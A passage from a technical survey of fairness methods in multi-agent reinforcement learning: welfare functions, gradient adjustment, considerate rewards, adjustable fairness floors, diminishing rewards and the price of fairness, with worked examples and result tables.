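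3. The algorithm divides each agent's advantage by that agent's expected return from the start of the episode, and adds up the results.
4. Every agent becomes more likely to repeat actions for which this total was positive, and less likely to repeat the others.

Suppose one agent has a return of 15 and another has a return of 5, and an action lowers the first agent's return by 2 and raises the second's by 1. The plain sum falls by 1, but dividing each change by that agent's return gives a weighted total of −2/15 + 1/5 ≈ 0.07. Because this total is positive, the agents learn to repeat the action.

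In the public goods game, the choice of welfare function determines whether cooperation can start. Suppose all four agents keep their tokens and one of them considers giving. Under the sum, it should give all ten, leaving it with 4 and the others with 14 each. With α = 1, it should give 6.25 tokens, if tokens are divisible, leaving it with 6.25 and the others with 12.5 each. At that point, one more token would lower the giver's payoff by 9.6% and raise each of the other three payoffs by 3.2%, so the percentage changes cancel out. Under maximin, it should give nothing, because giving even one token would lower its payoff to 9.4, the lowest in the group.

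Everyone keeping their tokens is therefore still an equilibrium for agents trained on maximin, even though maximin ranks everyone giving as the best outcome. With the generalised Gini function and weights that add up to 1, giving the first token raises the score only if the largest weight is below 0.4. With any finite α, including α = 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give everything. A smooth welfare function gets the agents out of the wasteful outcome and limits how much a lone giver sacrifices.

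### Why step-by-step rewards are not enough

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from each step. This works for the group's total return, but not for a score that applies a curve to each agent's return. With α = 0.5, a return of x scores 2√x. Ignoring discounting, an agent that gets four apples at once and an agent that gets one apple in each of four steps both have a return of 4, so both should score 4. If the designer applied the curve to each step's reward instead, the first agent would still score 4 but the second would score 8. Training would then favour a steady supply of apples, which has nothing to do with fairness between agents.

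The best action can also depend on what has happened so far. Siddique and colleagues give an example with two returns and a generalised Gini function. In the last step, one action adds 1 to the first return and another adds 1 to the second. It is better to raise the second return if the returns so far are 10 and 2, and the first if they are 2 and 10. The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that observes only the state cannot choose correctly in both.

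Their solution is to add the running totals R to what the policy observes, and to pay at each step the amount by which the score has risen:

reward at this step = W(R + new rewards) − W(R)

Over an episode, these payments add up to the final score minus the starting score. They have the same form as the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, without discounting, but they do not cancel out. The final score remains, and that is what the agents should maximise.

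With several agents, this method requires each agent to know every agent's running total. The gradient rule for α = 1 does not, because its weights depend on each agent's expected return from the start of an episode. It therefore promotes fairness in expected returns rather than in the returns agents actually collect.

### Fair on average or fair in every episode

Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether A or B gets all ten work slots. The payoffs to A and B are then either 30 and 0 or 0 and 10, with expected payoffs of 15 and 5. Always giving each agent five slots produces the same expected payoffs, so a welfare function applied to expected returns scores the two arrangements equally. If the designer instead scores each episode and averages the scores, maximin gives the coin toss 0 and the fixed split 5.

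Measuring the fairness of expected returns makes sense if good and bad episodes even out for the people the agents serve. Two households that share a network connection, for example, might be content to take turns getting the better video quality. Measuring fairness in each episode makes more sense if an episode happens only once, or if someone who gets nothing cannot wait for the next one.

Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires scoring the expected returns, but the rewards in their method of running totals add up to the score of each episode, and their theorem covers only the average of those scores. For the welfare functions described here, that average is never higher than the score of the expected returns. The method therefore raises a lower bound on their intended objective, and the two can differ widely when outcomes vary between episodes.

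Xu and colleagues' objective lies between these two. It scores the agents' expected returns from each starting position, then averages those scores. An agent that starts far from the apples must therefore still expect a reasonable share, and a better start in another episode doesn't fully make up for a poor one.

### Early systems: FEN and SOTO

Researchers were training groups of agents for fairness well before the recent algorithms. Jiang and Lu introduced FEN in 2019 in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. Siddique and colleagues describe its agents as coordinating by gossip, passing information among themselves instead of relying on a central controller. FEN's rewards depended on earlier events. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that such rewards break an assumption of Markov games, because the same action in the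 same state can bring different rewards at different times. Adding the relevant history to the state would restore the assumption, but the agents would then have a larger state to learn about.

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) introduced SOTO, which trains agents directly on a welfare function. According to Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, SOTO's theoretical guarantees rested on idealised assumptions, such as a concave objective, which has no lesser peaks where training could get stuck. The welfare function may be concave, but when neural networks control the agents, the agents' returns are generally not concave in the networks' parameters. Later work has tried to weaken these assumptions or make training more stable.

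### Adjusting the update when own and group interests conflict

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, left the rewards alone and changed how agents learn from them. Their algorithm, FCGrad, gives each agent two estimators, one for its own return and one for the group's average. Each estimator supplies a gradient, the direction in which the policy should change to raise that return. At every update, the agent follows these rules:

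1. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, it uses a weighted mix, with weight b on the group's gradient.
2. If they conflict and the agent's own expected return is below the group's average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the average.
3. If they conflict and its own return is above the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

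Suppose a policy has two settings, and the agent's own gradient is (2, 0) while the group's is (−1, 1). Raising the first setting would help the agent and hurt the group. If the agent is behind, removing the part of its gradient that conflicts with the group's leaves (1, 1). A small step in that direction still raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's average unchanged.

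FCGrad aims to make every agent's return equal the average, as maximin does in the work-slot example, though it doesn't maximise a welfare function. Kim and Sycara proved that the gap between an agent's return and the average closes if conflicts keep recurring while the gap remains. They acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice, and the weight b can affect whether they do. The rules also protect only an agent's own return and the average from its own updates, so when several agents learn at once, a neighbour's update can still lower an agent's return.

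The tests of FCGrad used three worlds from the suite by Guo and colleagues, each altered to favour some agents. In Unfair Coins, a green agent and a red agent each get a reward of 1 for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green. The total reward is highest when each agent collects only its own colour, but this leaves the red agent with almost nothing. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents always start near the apples and the other two start farther away.

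The Gini indices below are averages over four runs, and lower values mean more equality. The fixed mix combines the two gradients with a constant weight, whether or not they conflict.

| Training method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Group's average | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Fixed mix | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
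| FCGrad | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

In Cleanup, when agents were trained on the group's average return, one agent got most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. FCGrad reached a similar average return with a higher lowest return. In Harvest, it did better than the other methods on average return, geometric mean and lowest return. Inequity aversion was slightly more equal there (0.087 against FCGrad's 0.093, where lower is more equal), but its agents collected far fewer apples.

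Much of the improvement in Unfair Coins and Cleanup came simply from mixing the gradients. Handling conflicts separately made a larger difference in Harvest. The designer also has to tune b, which has the same role as w in reward sharing. Kim and Sycara used 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest, and found that values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best in Harvest.

### Logarithms against the plain sum in Cleanup

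The AAMAS conference paper by Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison of two welfare functions, the sum of logarithms and the plain sum. It also let an agent adopt the group's goal only partly. With an altruism level a between 0 and 1, agent i maximises

ln Vᵢ + a × (the sum of ln Vⱼ over the other agents)

At a = 0 each agent maximises only its own return, and at a = 1 all agents maximise the same score. Xu and colleagues write the altruism level as α, a letter that already has two other uses.

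They proved how much altruism a two-player dilemma requires. With R for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited, as before, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when T is greater than R and

a ≥ ln(T/R) / ln(R/S)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the required altruism level is 0.26, compared with 0.5 without logarithms. Taking logarithms lowers the requirement because defecting raises the defector's payoff by a third but cuts the cooperator's by two-thirds. However, mutual defection is also an equilibrium at 0.26, so meeting the condition doesn't remove bad equilibria.

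In the main experiment, seven agents with separate networks learned to play Cleanup in short episodes of 100 steps. Each agent saw only the area around it. At full altruism, the agents trained on logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven ate similar amounts. The agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40 apples. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini index was close to 0.8.

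Training on the fairer objective, the sum of logarithms, produced more apples than training on the plain sum, but this is because the agents trained on the plain sum learned badly. The plain sum measures the number of apples, so agents that maximised it successfully would have collected at least 120. Xu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the lazy-agent problem. Dividing by expected returns helps with this because it gives a large weight to an agent that has collected little, which makes its own occasional apple easier to distinguish from the noise.

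Results at different altruism levels support that explanation. Among agents trained on logarithms, an altruism level of 0.7 produced the most apples and full altruism the fewest. At 0.2, agents coordinated their cleaning less and harvested fewer apples than at 0.7. The Gini index stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 at all these levels. Partial altruism gave each agent a clearer signal about its own actions, and the logarithms were enough to keep the results fairly even.

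Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents were too few to make the apples scarce. They also inserted the weighted advantage into a standard algorithm without proving that the algorithm's guarantees still held. A second version, built on a simpler algorithm, trained so unsteadily that its results were hard to interpret. They suggested testing the plain sum again with more recent algorithms for a fairer comparison.

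### Training with guarantees

In June 2026, the same group made that comparison and addressed the missing proof. The α-fair algorithms of Xu and colleagues build on trust-region learning, which keeps each new policy close to the old one because estimates made under the old policy become unreliable further away. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the updates before its own. The algorithms differ from the existing method only in that they weight each agent's advantage by 1/(ν + Vⱼ)^α before adding it to the total. The constant ν, which is 0.1 in the experiments, prevents division by zero.

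Under the paper's assumptions, the fair score never falls from one update to the next, and it converges. Any joint policy that training settles on is a Nash equilibrium in the sense that no agent could raise the shared score by changing its policy alone. An agent might still be able to raise its own payoff. The example of a lone giver in the public goods game also showed that such an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome under maximin, although the theorem covers only finite α.

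The guarantee requires a penalty on policy changes, and its size depends on ν and α. One part of the penalty is proportional to α/ν^(1+α), which rises from 16 to 474 as α goes from 0.5 to 1.5. Such a large penalty would make learning extremely slow, so the practical algorithms instead set a fixed limit on how far each policy can move. They therefore follow the proof only approximately, as do the standard algorithms they build on.

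Xu and colleagues tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Harvest and Cleanup. They compared the results with those of the same trust-region methods trained on the plain sum, and with those of their earlier method, which uses logarithms with full altruism.

| World | Compared with training on the sum | Compared with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Slightly more apples and a lower Gini index | One version about equal on both measures; the other collected fewer apples but was more equal |
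| Cleanup | Minimal advantage in apples; more equal at higher α | The earlier method seemed better |

With a better algorithm, the large advantage over the plain sum in Cleanup almost disappeared, which supports the view that the sum had failed earlier because of poor training. The earlier method lacked the newer one's theoretical guarantee but did as well or better in several comparisons, so the stronger theory has not yet produced clearly better results. Xu and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final results. The shaded ranges on the curves show variation over nearby points in training, not between repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

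Higher values of α generally made the outcomes more equal, but training became unstable above 1, and one version at α = 1.5 had sharp drops in Cleanup. The weights on each agent's return help explain the instability. If one agent's expected return is 20, another's is 0 and ν = 0.1, an extra unit for the poorer agent counts about 200 times as much as one for the richer agent at α = 1, and about 2,850 times as much at α = 1.5. Every agent's training then depends on the estimates for whichever agent is learning worst, and those estimates may be poor because that agent has rarely earned anything. Smaller policy steps only partly solved the problem.

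The method also assumes positive rewards and agents that can see the full state. It could be adapted to partial observations, but the guarantees would no longer apply.

### Steering a policy after training

All of these methods require the designer to choose a welfare function before training. If a regulator or a client later asks for a different one, the designer has to retrain the agents. In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues proposed leaving a trained policy unchanged and correcting its choices while it runs.

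First, the existing policy plays a number of episodes with some random actions mixed in. From these records, a separate network called QFair learns to estimate how much each action will add to the welfare score, given the current state and the running totals. When the policy is in use, the system multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its estimated contribution:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(λ × welfare estimate)

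The setting λ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their welfare estimates are −1 and +1. With λ = 1, the correction changes the probabilities to about 0.35 and 0.65. If the policy had given the fairer action a probability of one in a million, the same correction would leave it very unlikely. Steering can therefore make occasional fair behaviour more common, but it can hardly create behaviour that training has eliminated.

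Siddique and colleagues tried this with three common learning algorithms and a generalised Gini function. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the steered policies kept the two populations more even than policies trained directly for fairness did. They also achieved a higher minimum and a competitive total.

Results were weaker in Harvest-Regrow, where an agent collects four crops and fairness means collecting similar amounts of value from each. With the algorithm PPO, the average results over five seeds were:

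| Policy | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same policy, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Steering raised the total by 15%, which suggests that the original policy had not learned to maximise the sum well. But 90% of the reward still came from a single crop, and the crop with the lowest reward contributed almost nothing. Training on the Gini function from the start spread the reward far more evenly, but the total was much lower. It also did not work reliably, since with another algorithm, A2C, the policy trained on the Gini function still got almost all of its reward from one crop.

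The tests also involved only one decision-maker at a time, and the separate returns belonged to species or crops. In a team, each agent would need up-to-date totals for everyone, and steering one agent would change the others' situation. The method could still be useful where retraining a whole team is impractical, but Siddique and colleagues have not tested it on agents that learn or act together.

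## The case for limiting what an agent may do to others

An agent trained on a welfare function tries to raise the group's score at every step, even when its actions make no difference to anyone else. A designer can instead let each agent pursue its own task and restrict it only where it would harm others. The rule may require the agent to leave others able to do their own tasks, or require some measure of fairness to stay above a set minimum.

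The main argument for limits is that agents give something up only where somebody would otherwise suffer. An agent collecting apples that nobody else can reach loses nothing under such a limit, whereas reward sharing would still add noise from its neighbours' results to its reward. Limits also suit agents with different owners. Someone who wouldn't pay for a robot that does the neighbours' chores may still accept that it shouldn't get in their way. A minimum reward is also easier to discuss than a weight. A client with no opinion on whether α should be 1 or 2 can still say that no agent should receive a reward below 5.

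### A reward for what others can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put this idea into the reward of a single learning agent. In their main example, an agent cooks in a shared student kitchen, and others use the kitchen once it has finished. The agent earns its ordinary reward r at every step. When it finishes, leaving the kitchen in state s′, it also earns a reward for how well the others can do from there:

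designed reward before the last step = κ₁ × r

designed reward at the last step = κ₁ × r + γ × κ₂ × F(s′)

Alamdari and colleagues call κ₁ and κ₂ caring coefficients and write them as α. The agent is selfish when κ₂ is 0 and ignores its own reward when κ₁ is 0.

The term F comes from value functions. A value function V gives the return that somebody can expect from each state onwards. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it works with a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Alamdari and colleagues combined them in three ways:

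| Version | F(s′) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) × V(s′) | Avoiding harm and giving help |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) on the list | Looking after whoever would do worst |
| Loss only | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Leaving others no worse off than in the starting state s₀ |

The loss-only version is the closest to a limit, because the agent earns nothing extra for improving on the starting state.

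This method requires the agent to estimate what others could achieve from every state in which it might finish, but the agent does not need to know how many others there are or which actions they can take. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers supplied the value functions, and in most cases the agent was certain which one was right. The experiments therefore did not test whether an agent could acquire this knowledge itself.

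Another version needs only a list of tasks that others may want to start. F is then the probability that they can still start the next task from s′.

Alamdari and colleagues treated the others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, because in many real settings they are people the agent can't control or count on to cooperate. The problem is much easier when only one agent learns, because standard single-agent methods work and the designer doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium a group will reach. But the model leaves out people who act at the same time as the agent, adapt to it or take advantage of it.

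### Results in the kitchen and the workshop

In the kitchen, each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. Alamdari and colleagues compared their expected-return version with a selfish agent and with an agent that considers only the tasks it might want to do itself later, which they adapted from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The table shows how many more steps the cook and then the next agent took than each would need if it started in the original kitchen and considered nobody.

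| Cook's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, 0 |
| Own task and own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, next agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Own task and others' returns | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the selfish cook left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients, while both alternatives spent one step closing it. The two alternatives behaved differently in the peanut task, where the next agent had an allergy. The cook that considered only its own later needs took one step to wipe down the kitchen, and only the cook that considered the other agent's needs took the two steps to disinfect it. In the salt task, a tall cook that considered only itself could leave the salt on a shelf that a shorter agent took longer to reach. In the cookies task, the cook turned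 on an oven it didn't need and saved the next agent two steps of waiting.

A second experiment varied κ₂ in a workshop where agents need a single shared key to make boxes. At κ₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make anything. At slightly higher values, the first agent returned the key before leaving and lost little or no reward by doing so. At much higher values, it carried materials to the factory for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

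The fall follows from the formula. With κ₁ at 1 and no discounting, the agent will give up as much as κ₂ of its own reward to add 1 to the other's. If κ₂ is above 1, the agent can therefore make sacrifices that lower the total reward.

A high weight on one neighbour's return can also lead the agent to harm someone else. In a third example, a neighbour loses 20 whenever somebody walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. With a weight of 0 on her return, the agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, because preventing her loss of 20 from the next walker now counts as 200. The fence then forces that walker, who had done nothing yet, to take the longer path.

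The reward at the end can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If it expects a large penalty for the state in which it leaves the kitchen, it may stay there forever. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, rewards are not discounted and some way of finishing exists, because the penalties for staying forever would add up without limit. This guarantee does not cover designs that use discounting or positive rewards.

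### A fairness floor and an adjustable penalty

The caring coefficients set how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards relative to its own, but they don't guarantee anyone a particular result. A floor guarantees an agent a minimum payoff. Suppose the designer who divides ten work slots wants the largest total payoff that still gives agent B at least 5. Each agent then gets five slots, with payoffs of 15 for agent A and 5 for agent B. No weight in the generalised Gini function makes this split the only optimum.

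To train agents towards a floor, designers usually add a term to the score, with a multiplier λ:

score = sum of payoffs + λ × (B's payoff − 5)

Moving a slot from A to B lowers the sum of payoffs by 2 and raises the second term by λ. A therefore gets every slot if λ is fixed below 2, and B gets every slot if it is fixed above 2. At exactly 2, every split has the same score. No fixed penalty therefore selects the split of 15 and 5.

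An adjustable multiplier λ rises after each round in which B gets less than the floor and drops after each round in which B gets more, though never below zero. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.06 for each unit of shortfall or excess. A gets every slot for seven rounds, while λ rises to 2.1. B then gets every slot for one round, λ drops to 1.8, and from then on the two agents take turns getting every slot. Their average payoffs approach 15 for A and 5 for B, but B still gets nothing in every other round.

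Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple patrol task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible between them, and no fixed weighting of the rewards leads it to the right policy. They proved that if some policy can exceed every floor by a margin, continually adjusting the multipliers λ makes the long-run averages meet every floor and brings the main objective close to its best possible value. This guarantee applies to the whole sequence of behaviour, not to the policy at any one moment, so a designer cannot stop adjusting λ and keep the latest policy. They therefore let the policy observe the multipliers and kept updating them while the system ran.

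### AdaFair-MARL

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, used an adjustable multiplier to divide work within a team. Their floor applies to Jain's index, a fairness measure common in computer networking. If w₁ to wₙ are the numbers of tasks that n agents complete, the index is

J = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (n × (w₁² + … + wₙ²))

It is 1 when all agents do the same amount and 1/n when one agent does everything. Training repeats four steps:

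1. The agents act, and the system counts the tasks that each has completed.
2. The system subtracts λ × (floor − J) from the team's shared reward.
3. The agents update their policies on the result.
4. The multiplier λ rises if J has been below the floor, averaged over the episode with later steps counting for less, and falls if J has been above it. It always stays between 0 and 20.

If the penalty λ is fixed, the floor does not affect training in episodes of equal length, because λ × floor is the same whatever the agents do.

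Ekpo and colleagues tested the method in a simulated hospital, where three agents with different skills resuscitate a patient. They have to fetch a board, place it under the patient, compress the chest, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Task success | Multiplier | Jain's index | Episodes that met the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
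| Task reward only | 83% | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 87% | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 90% | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| Floor of 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Floor of 0.85 | 86% | 20 | 0.93 | 99% |

When agents received only the task reward, one agent did almost all the work. Agents divided the work more evenly under every floor than under either fixed penalty, and success rates were at least as high as without a fairness term. After correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement in Jain's index was statistically significant for the floors of 0.65 and 0.85 but not for the other two.

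The figures for how often the floor held are harder to accept. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least about 0.74, but Ekpo and colleagues report 0.67. At a floor of 0.65, every episode supposedly met the floor, yet the average is below it. The two columns, as the paper defines them, therefore cannot describe the same episodes.

At the strictest floor, the multiplier λ ended at its cap of 20 in every run, as if the agents were still falling short. This is possibly because λ responds to the index throughout the episode, while the table gives the index at the end. After the first task, one agent has done all the work so far, so the index starts at 0.33 however fairly the agents share the rest. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of this kind of gap, since it isn't obvious what a limit on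 a discounted sum implies for the designer's original requirement.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting the penalty. A multiplier that stays at 20 acts as a fixed penalty, yet it coincided with an index of 0.93, while a fixed penalty of 30 reached only 0.47. The difference might be due to how λ changed during training, or the earlier work that reported the fixed-penalty results might have measured balance differently. A run with λ fixed at 20, measured with the same index, would help to settle this.

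Designers can also do without a central multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent keeps its own multiplier and raises it when it observes a shortfall. The agents use the average of these multipliers when they choose actions.

### Diminishing rewards

All of these methods need information about the other agents. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, proposed a limit that needs none. Each agent adds up its own rewards over the last few steps, and the larger this total I is, the less its next reward counts:

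designed reward = payoff × f(I)

One choice for f is e^(−I/τ). With τ = 2, an apple counts for 1 if the agent has eaten nothing recently, 0.37 if it has eaten two apples and 0.14 if it has eaten four. Another choice is a step function, where rewards count in full up to a threshold and not at all beyond it. In a harsher version, the agent gets −1 for every step beyond the threshold. The agent can observe its own recent total, so it can learn when to stop.

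Sun and colleagues tested this in 2018 with agents of unequal speed that gathered apples or chased prey on a small grid. The faster agent took two steps for every one the slower agent took. With diminishing rewards, the faster agent left more for the slower one but still collected more itself. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they didn't want agents of different ability to get equal shares. The step function worked over the widest range of thresholds.

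The effect was strong when apples grew back quickly and weak when they were scarce. A faster agent that rarely finds an apple never becomes satisfied, so the rule protects the slower agent least when it most needs protection. The rule can also waste resources, since a satisfied agent leaves apples uneaten even if no other agent wants them. Sun and colleagues note that the total harvest tends to fall, because new apples appear only after agents eat the old ones. Because only recent rewards count, an agent that spaces out its meals keeps the full reward for each, so the rule limits how fast an agent takes apples but not how many it takes.

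Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that owners of strong agents have no reason to limit what their agents may do to others. They proposed that compliant agents detect and boycott those that don't comply. But this requires agents to see one another's rewards, so the method loses its main advantage of working without that information.

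### Rewards for fair combinations of actions

Kampik and Spieker (2019), in *Learning Agents of Bounded Rationality*, built a fairness test into the reward. For two agents, the environment ranks all combinations of actions from each agent's point of view and finds the fair ones. It then rewards both agents according to how close their actions came to the nearest fair combination.

Their example has two agents that can each move up or down. The first word in each pair is agent 1's move.

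| Actions | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| up, down | 1st | 2nd |
| up, up | 2nd | 4th |
| down, down | 3rd | 3rd |
| down, up | 4th | 1st |

A combination is envy-free in their sense if both agents rank it equally, or if the worse-off agent could do better only by pushing the other below the worse-off agent's present rank. "Up, down" passes because agent 2 gets its second choice and could get its first only through "down, up", which is agent 1's last choice. "Down, down" also passes, because both agents rank it third. The other two combinations fail, because in each the worse-off agent would do better under "down, down", which would not put the other below the worse-off agent's present rank. Both agents prefer "up, down" to "down, down", so "down, down" is not Pareto efficient among the envy-free combinations, and "up, down" is the only fair equilibrium.

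Kampik and Spieker trained two agents in a small grid world where collecting coins or repairs takes coins or health from the other agent. After some learning, the agents avoided actions that endangered each other's lives, even profitable ones. They report no measurements and no comparison with other rewards. They call the example preliminary and their definition of fairness an approximation based on intuition, and they had not yet tested the agents among selfish ones. The method also does not account for the size of the gap between a first and a second choice, which might be one coin or an agent's life.

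### Mistakes about what others want

A considerate agent with wrong beliefs about others can do harm while trying to avoid it. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. In the peanut task, for example, the cook that judged the kitchen by its own needs left it unusable for the next agent. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann et al., 2019) uses this kind of projection as its method, estimating another's reward by having the agent imagine itself in the other's place. This works only to the extent that the two want the same things. The problem is worse when the others are AI systems whose interests nobody knows. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how AI models treat one another, acknowledges that it applies human ideas of welfare and may count the wrong outcomes as good.

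One response is to protect what others are able to do, which doesn't require guessing their goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured a bystander's empowerment, the degree to which its actions determine where it ends up. A bystander that reaches the same state whatever it does has zero empowerment. They trained an assistant to help one user in 400 small grid worlds while a bystander pursued its own goals nearby. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and reward. The worst case was an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it often did when the bystander moved near the user.

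Yang, Cakmak and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a measure of control may also count things people don't want to control.

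### What counts as harm, and who sets the floor

To limit harm, the designer has to decide what to compare an outcome with. In some of the grid worlds, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counted as a loss of empowerment for the bystander because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, but it was no loss compared with having no assistant.

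The same question arises in the public goods game. Suppose three agents always keep their tokens, and the fourth has κ₁ = 1 and gives each of the others' value functions a probability of one third. Each token the fourth agent gives lowers its own return by 0.6 and raises the others' expected return by 0.4, so under the expected-return version it gives everything if κ₂ is above 1.5, ignoring discounting. Under the loss-only version, with everyone keeping as the starting point, it gives nothing at any κ₂, because the others lose nothing when it keeps. If the starting point were everyone giving, a lone keeper would be taking 4 from each of the others. A rule against harm can therefore stop an agent from stripping a patch in Harvest, but it may not get anyone to clean the river in Cleanup, where the waste is present from the start.

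Choosing a floor is also a judgement, and its effect can be surprising. If three agents complete twelve tasks, Jain's index is 0.67 when they do 8, 2 and 2, and also 0.67 when they do 6, 6 and 0. A floor of 0.65 therefore allows one agent to do nothing. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests larger caring coefficients for those with lower expected returns, or letting each group vote on what the agent should value on its behalf. Somebody still has to decide how large the coefficients are or who gets a vote.

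### Floors that agents cannot reach

The guarantees for adjustable multipliers apply only if some policy can meet the floor. If none can, the multiplier λ keeps rising. Suppose the designer of the work slots sets a floor of 12 for B, which can earn at most 10. Once λ passes 2, B gets every slot in every round, the total falls from 30 to 10, and B is still below the floor. Capping λ stops the growth but doesn't solve the problem. With a cap of 1.5, A would get every slot and the floor would have no effect. The cap would then determine the allocation, even if the designer chose it only to keep training stable.

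A designer can easily set an impossible fairness floor by accident when the agents in a team have different skills. If one of three agents cannot do any of the tasks that count, Jain's index cannot exceed 0.67, so the team cannot meet a floor of 0.75 however well the others cooperate. A designer can check for this by first training the team on the fairness measure alone. If the best index the team reaches is below the intended floor, either the floor is too high or the training method is too weak to find a policy that meets it.

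## How much performance fairness costs, and who pays

Even a fairness floor that agents can reach may lower the group's total, and the better-placed agent's loss can differ widely from the group's. When the designer of the ten work slots guarantees agent B a payoff of 5, the total falls from 30 to 20, while agent A's payoff falls from 30 to 15.

### What the group loses and what one agent gives up

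In the public goods game, consideration can make everyone better off, because each of the four agents gets 16 instead of 10 if they all give. In the work-slot example, no division is better for both agents than another, because for each slot moved from A to B, A loses 3 and B gains 1.

The price of fairness measures only the group's loss:

price of fairness = (largest possible sum − sum under the fair outcome) / largest possible sum

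The comparison is with the best total that any behaviour could produce, not with the total that selfish agents reach. In the work-slot example, the price depends on the welfare function:

| Welfare function | A gives up | B gains | The group loses | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17% |
| α = 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| α = 2 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 42% |
| Maximin | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 50% |

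In every row, B gains a third of what A gives up and the rest is lost, because the designer moves slots, which are worth less to B. If A could instead do all the work and hand over part of its payoff, the two agents could end with 25 and 5, or with 15 each, and the group would lose nothing. A would then give up 1 unit of payoff for each unit B gains, instead of 3. Such transfers need a payoff that both agents value and a way to enforce the handover, such as a contract.

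A measured total can also include reward lost to enforcement, such as the fines in Harvest. That loss comes from the method used to reach a fair outcome, and another method might avoid it.

### Worst-case bounds

The term "price of fairness" comes from Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, who asked how high the price can get when a central planner divides resources among n agents. They assumed that the planner can also choose any mixture of two possible outcomes, for instance by dividing time between them. For their main bounds, they also assumed that all agents have the same best case, meaning the most that an agent could get if the planner served it alone. Under these assumptions, the price is at most

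- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness (α = 1);
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

| Agents | Proportional fairness | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
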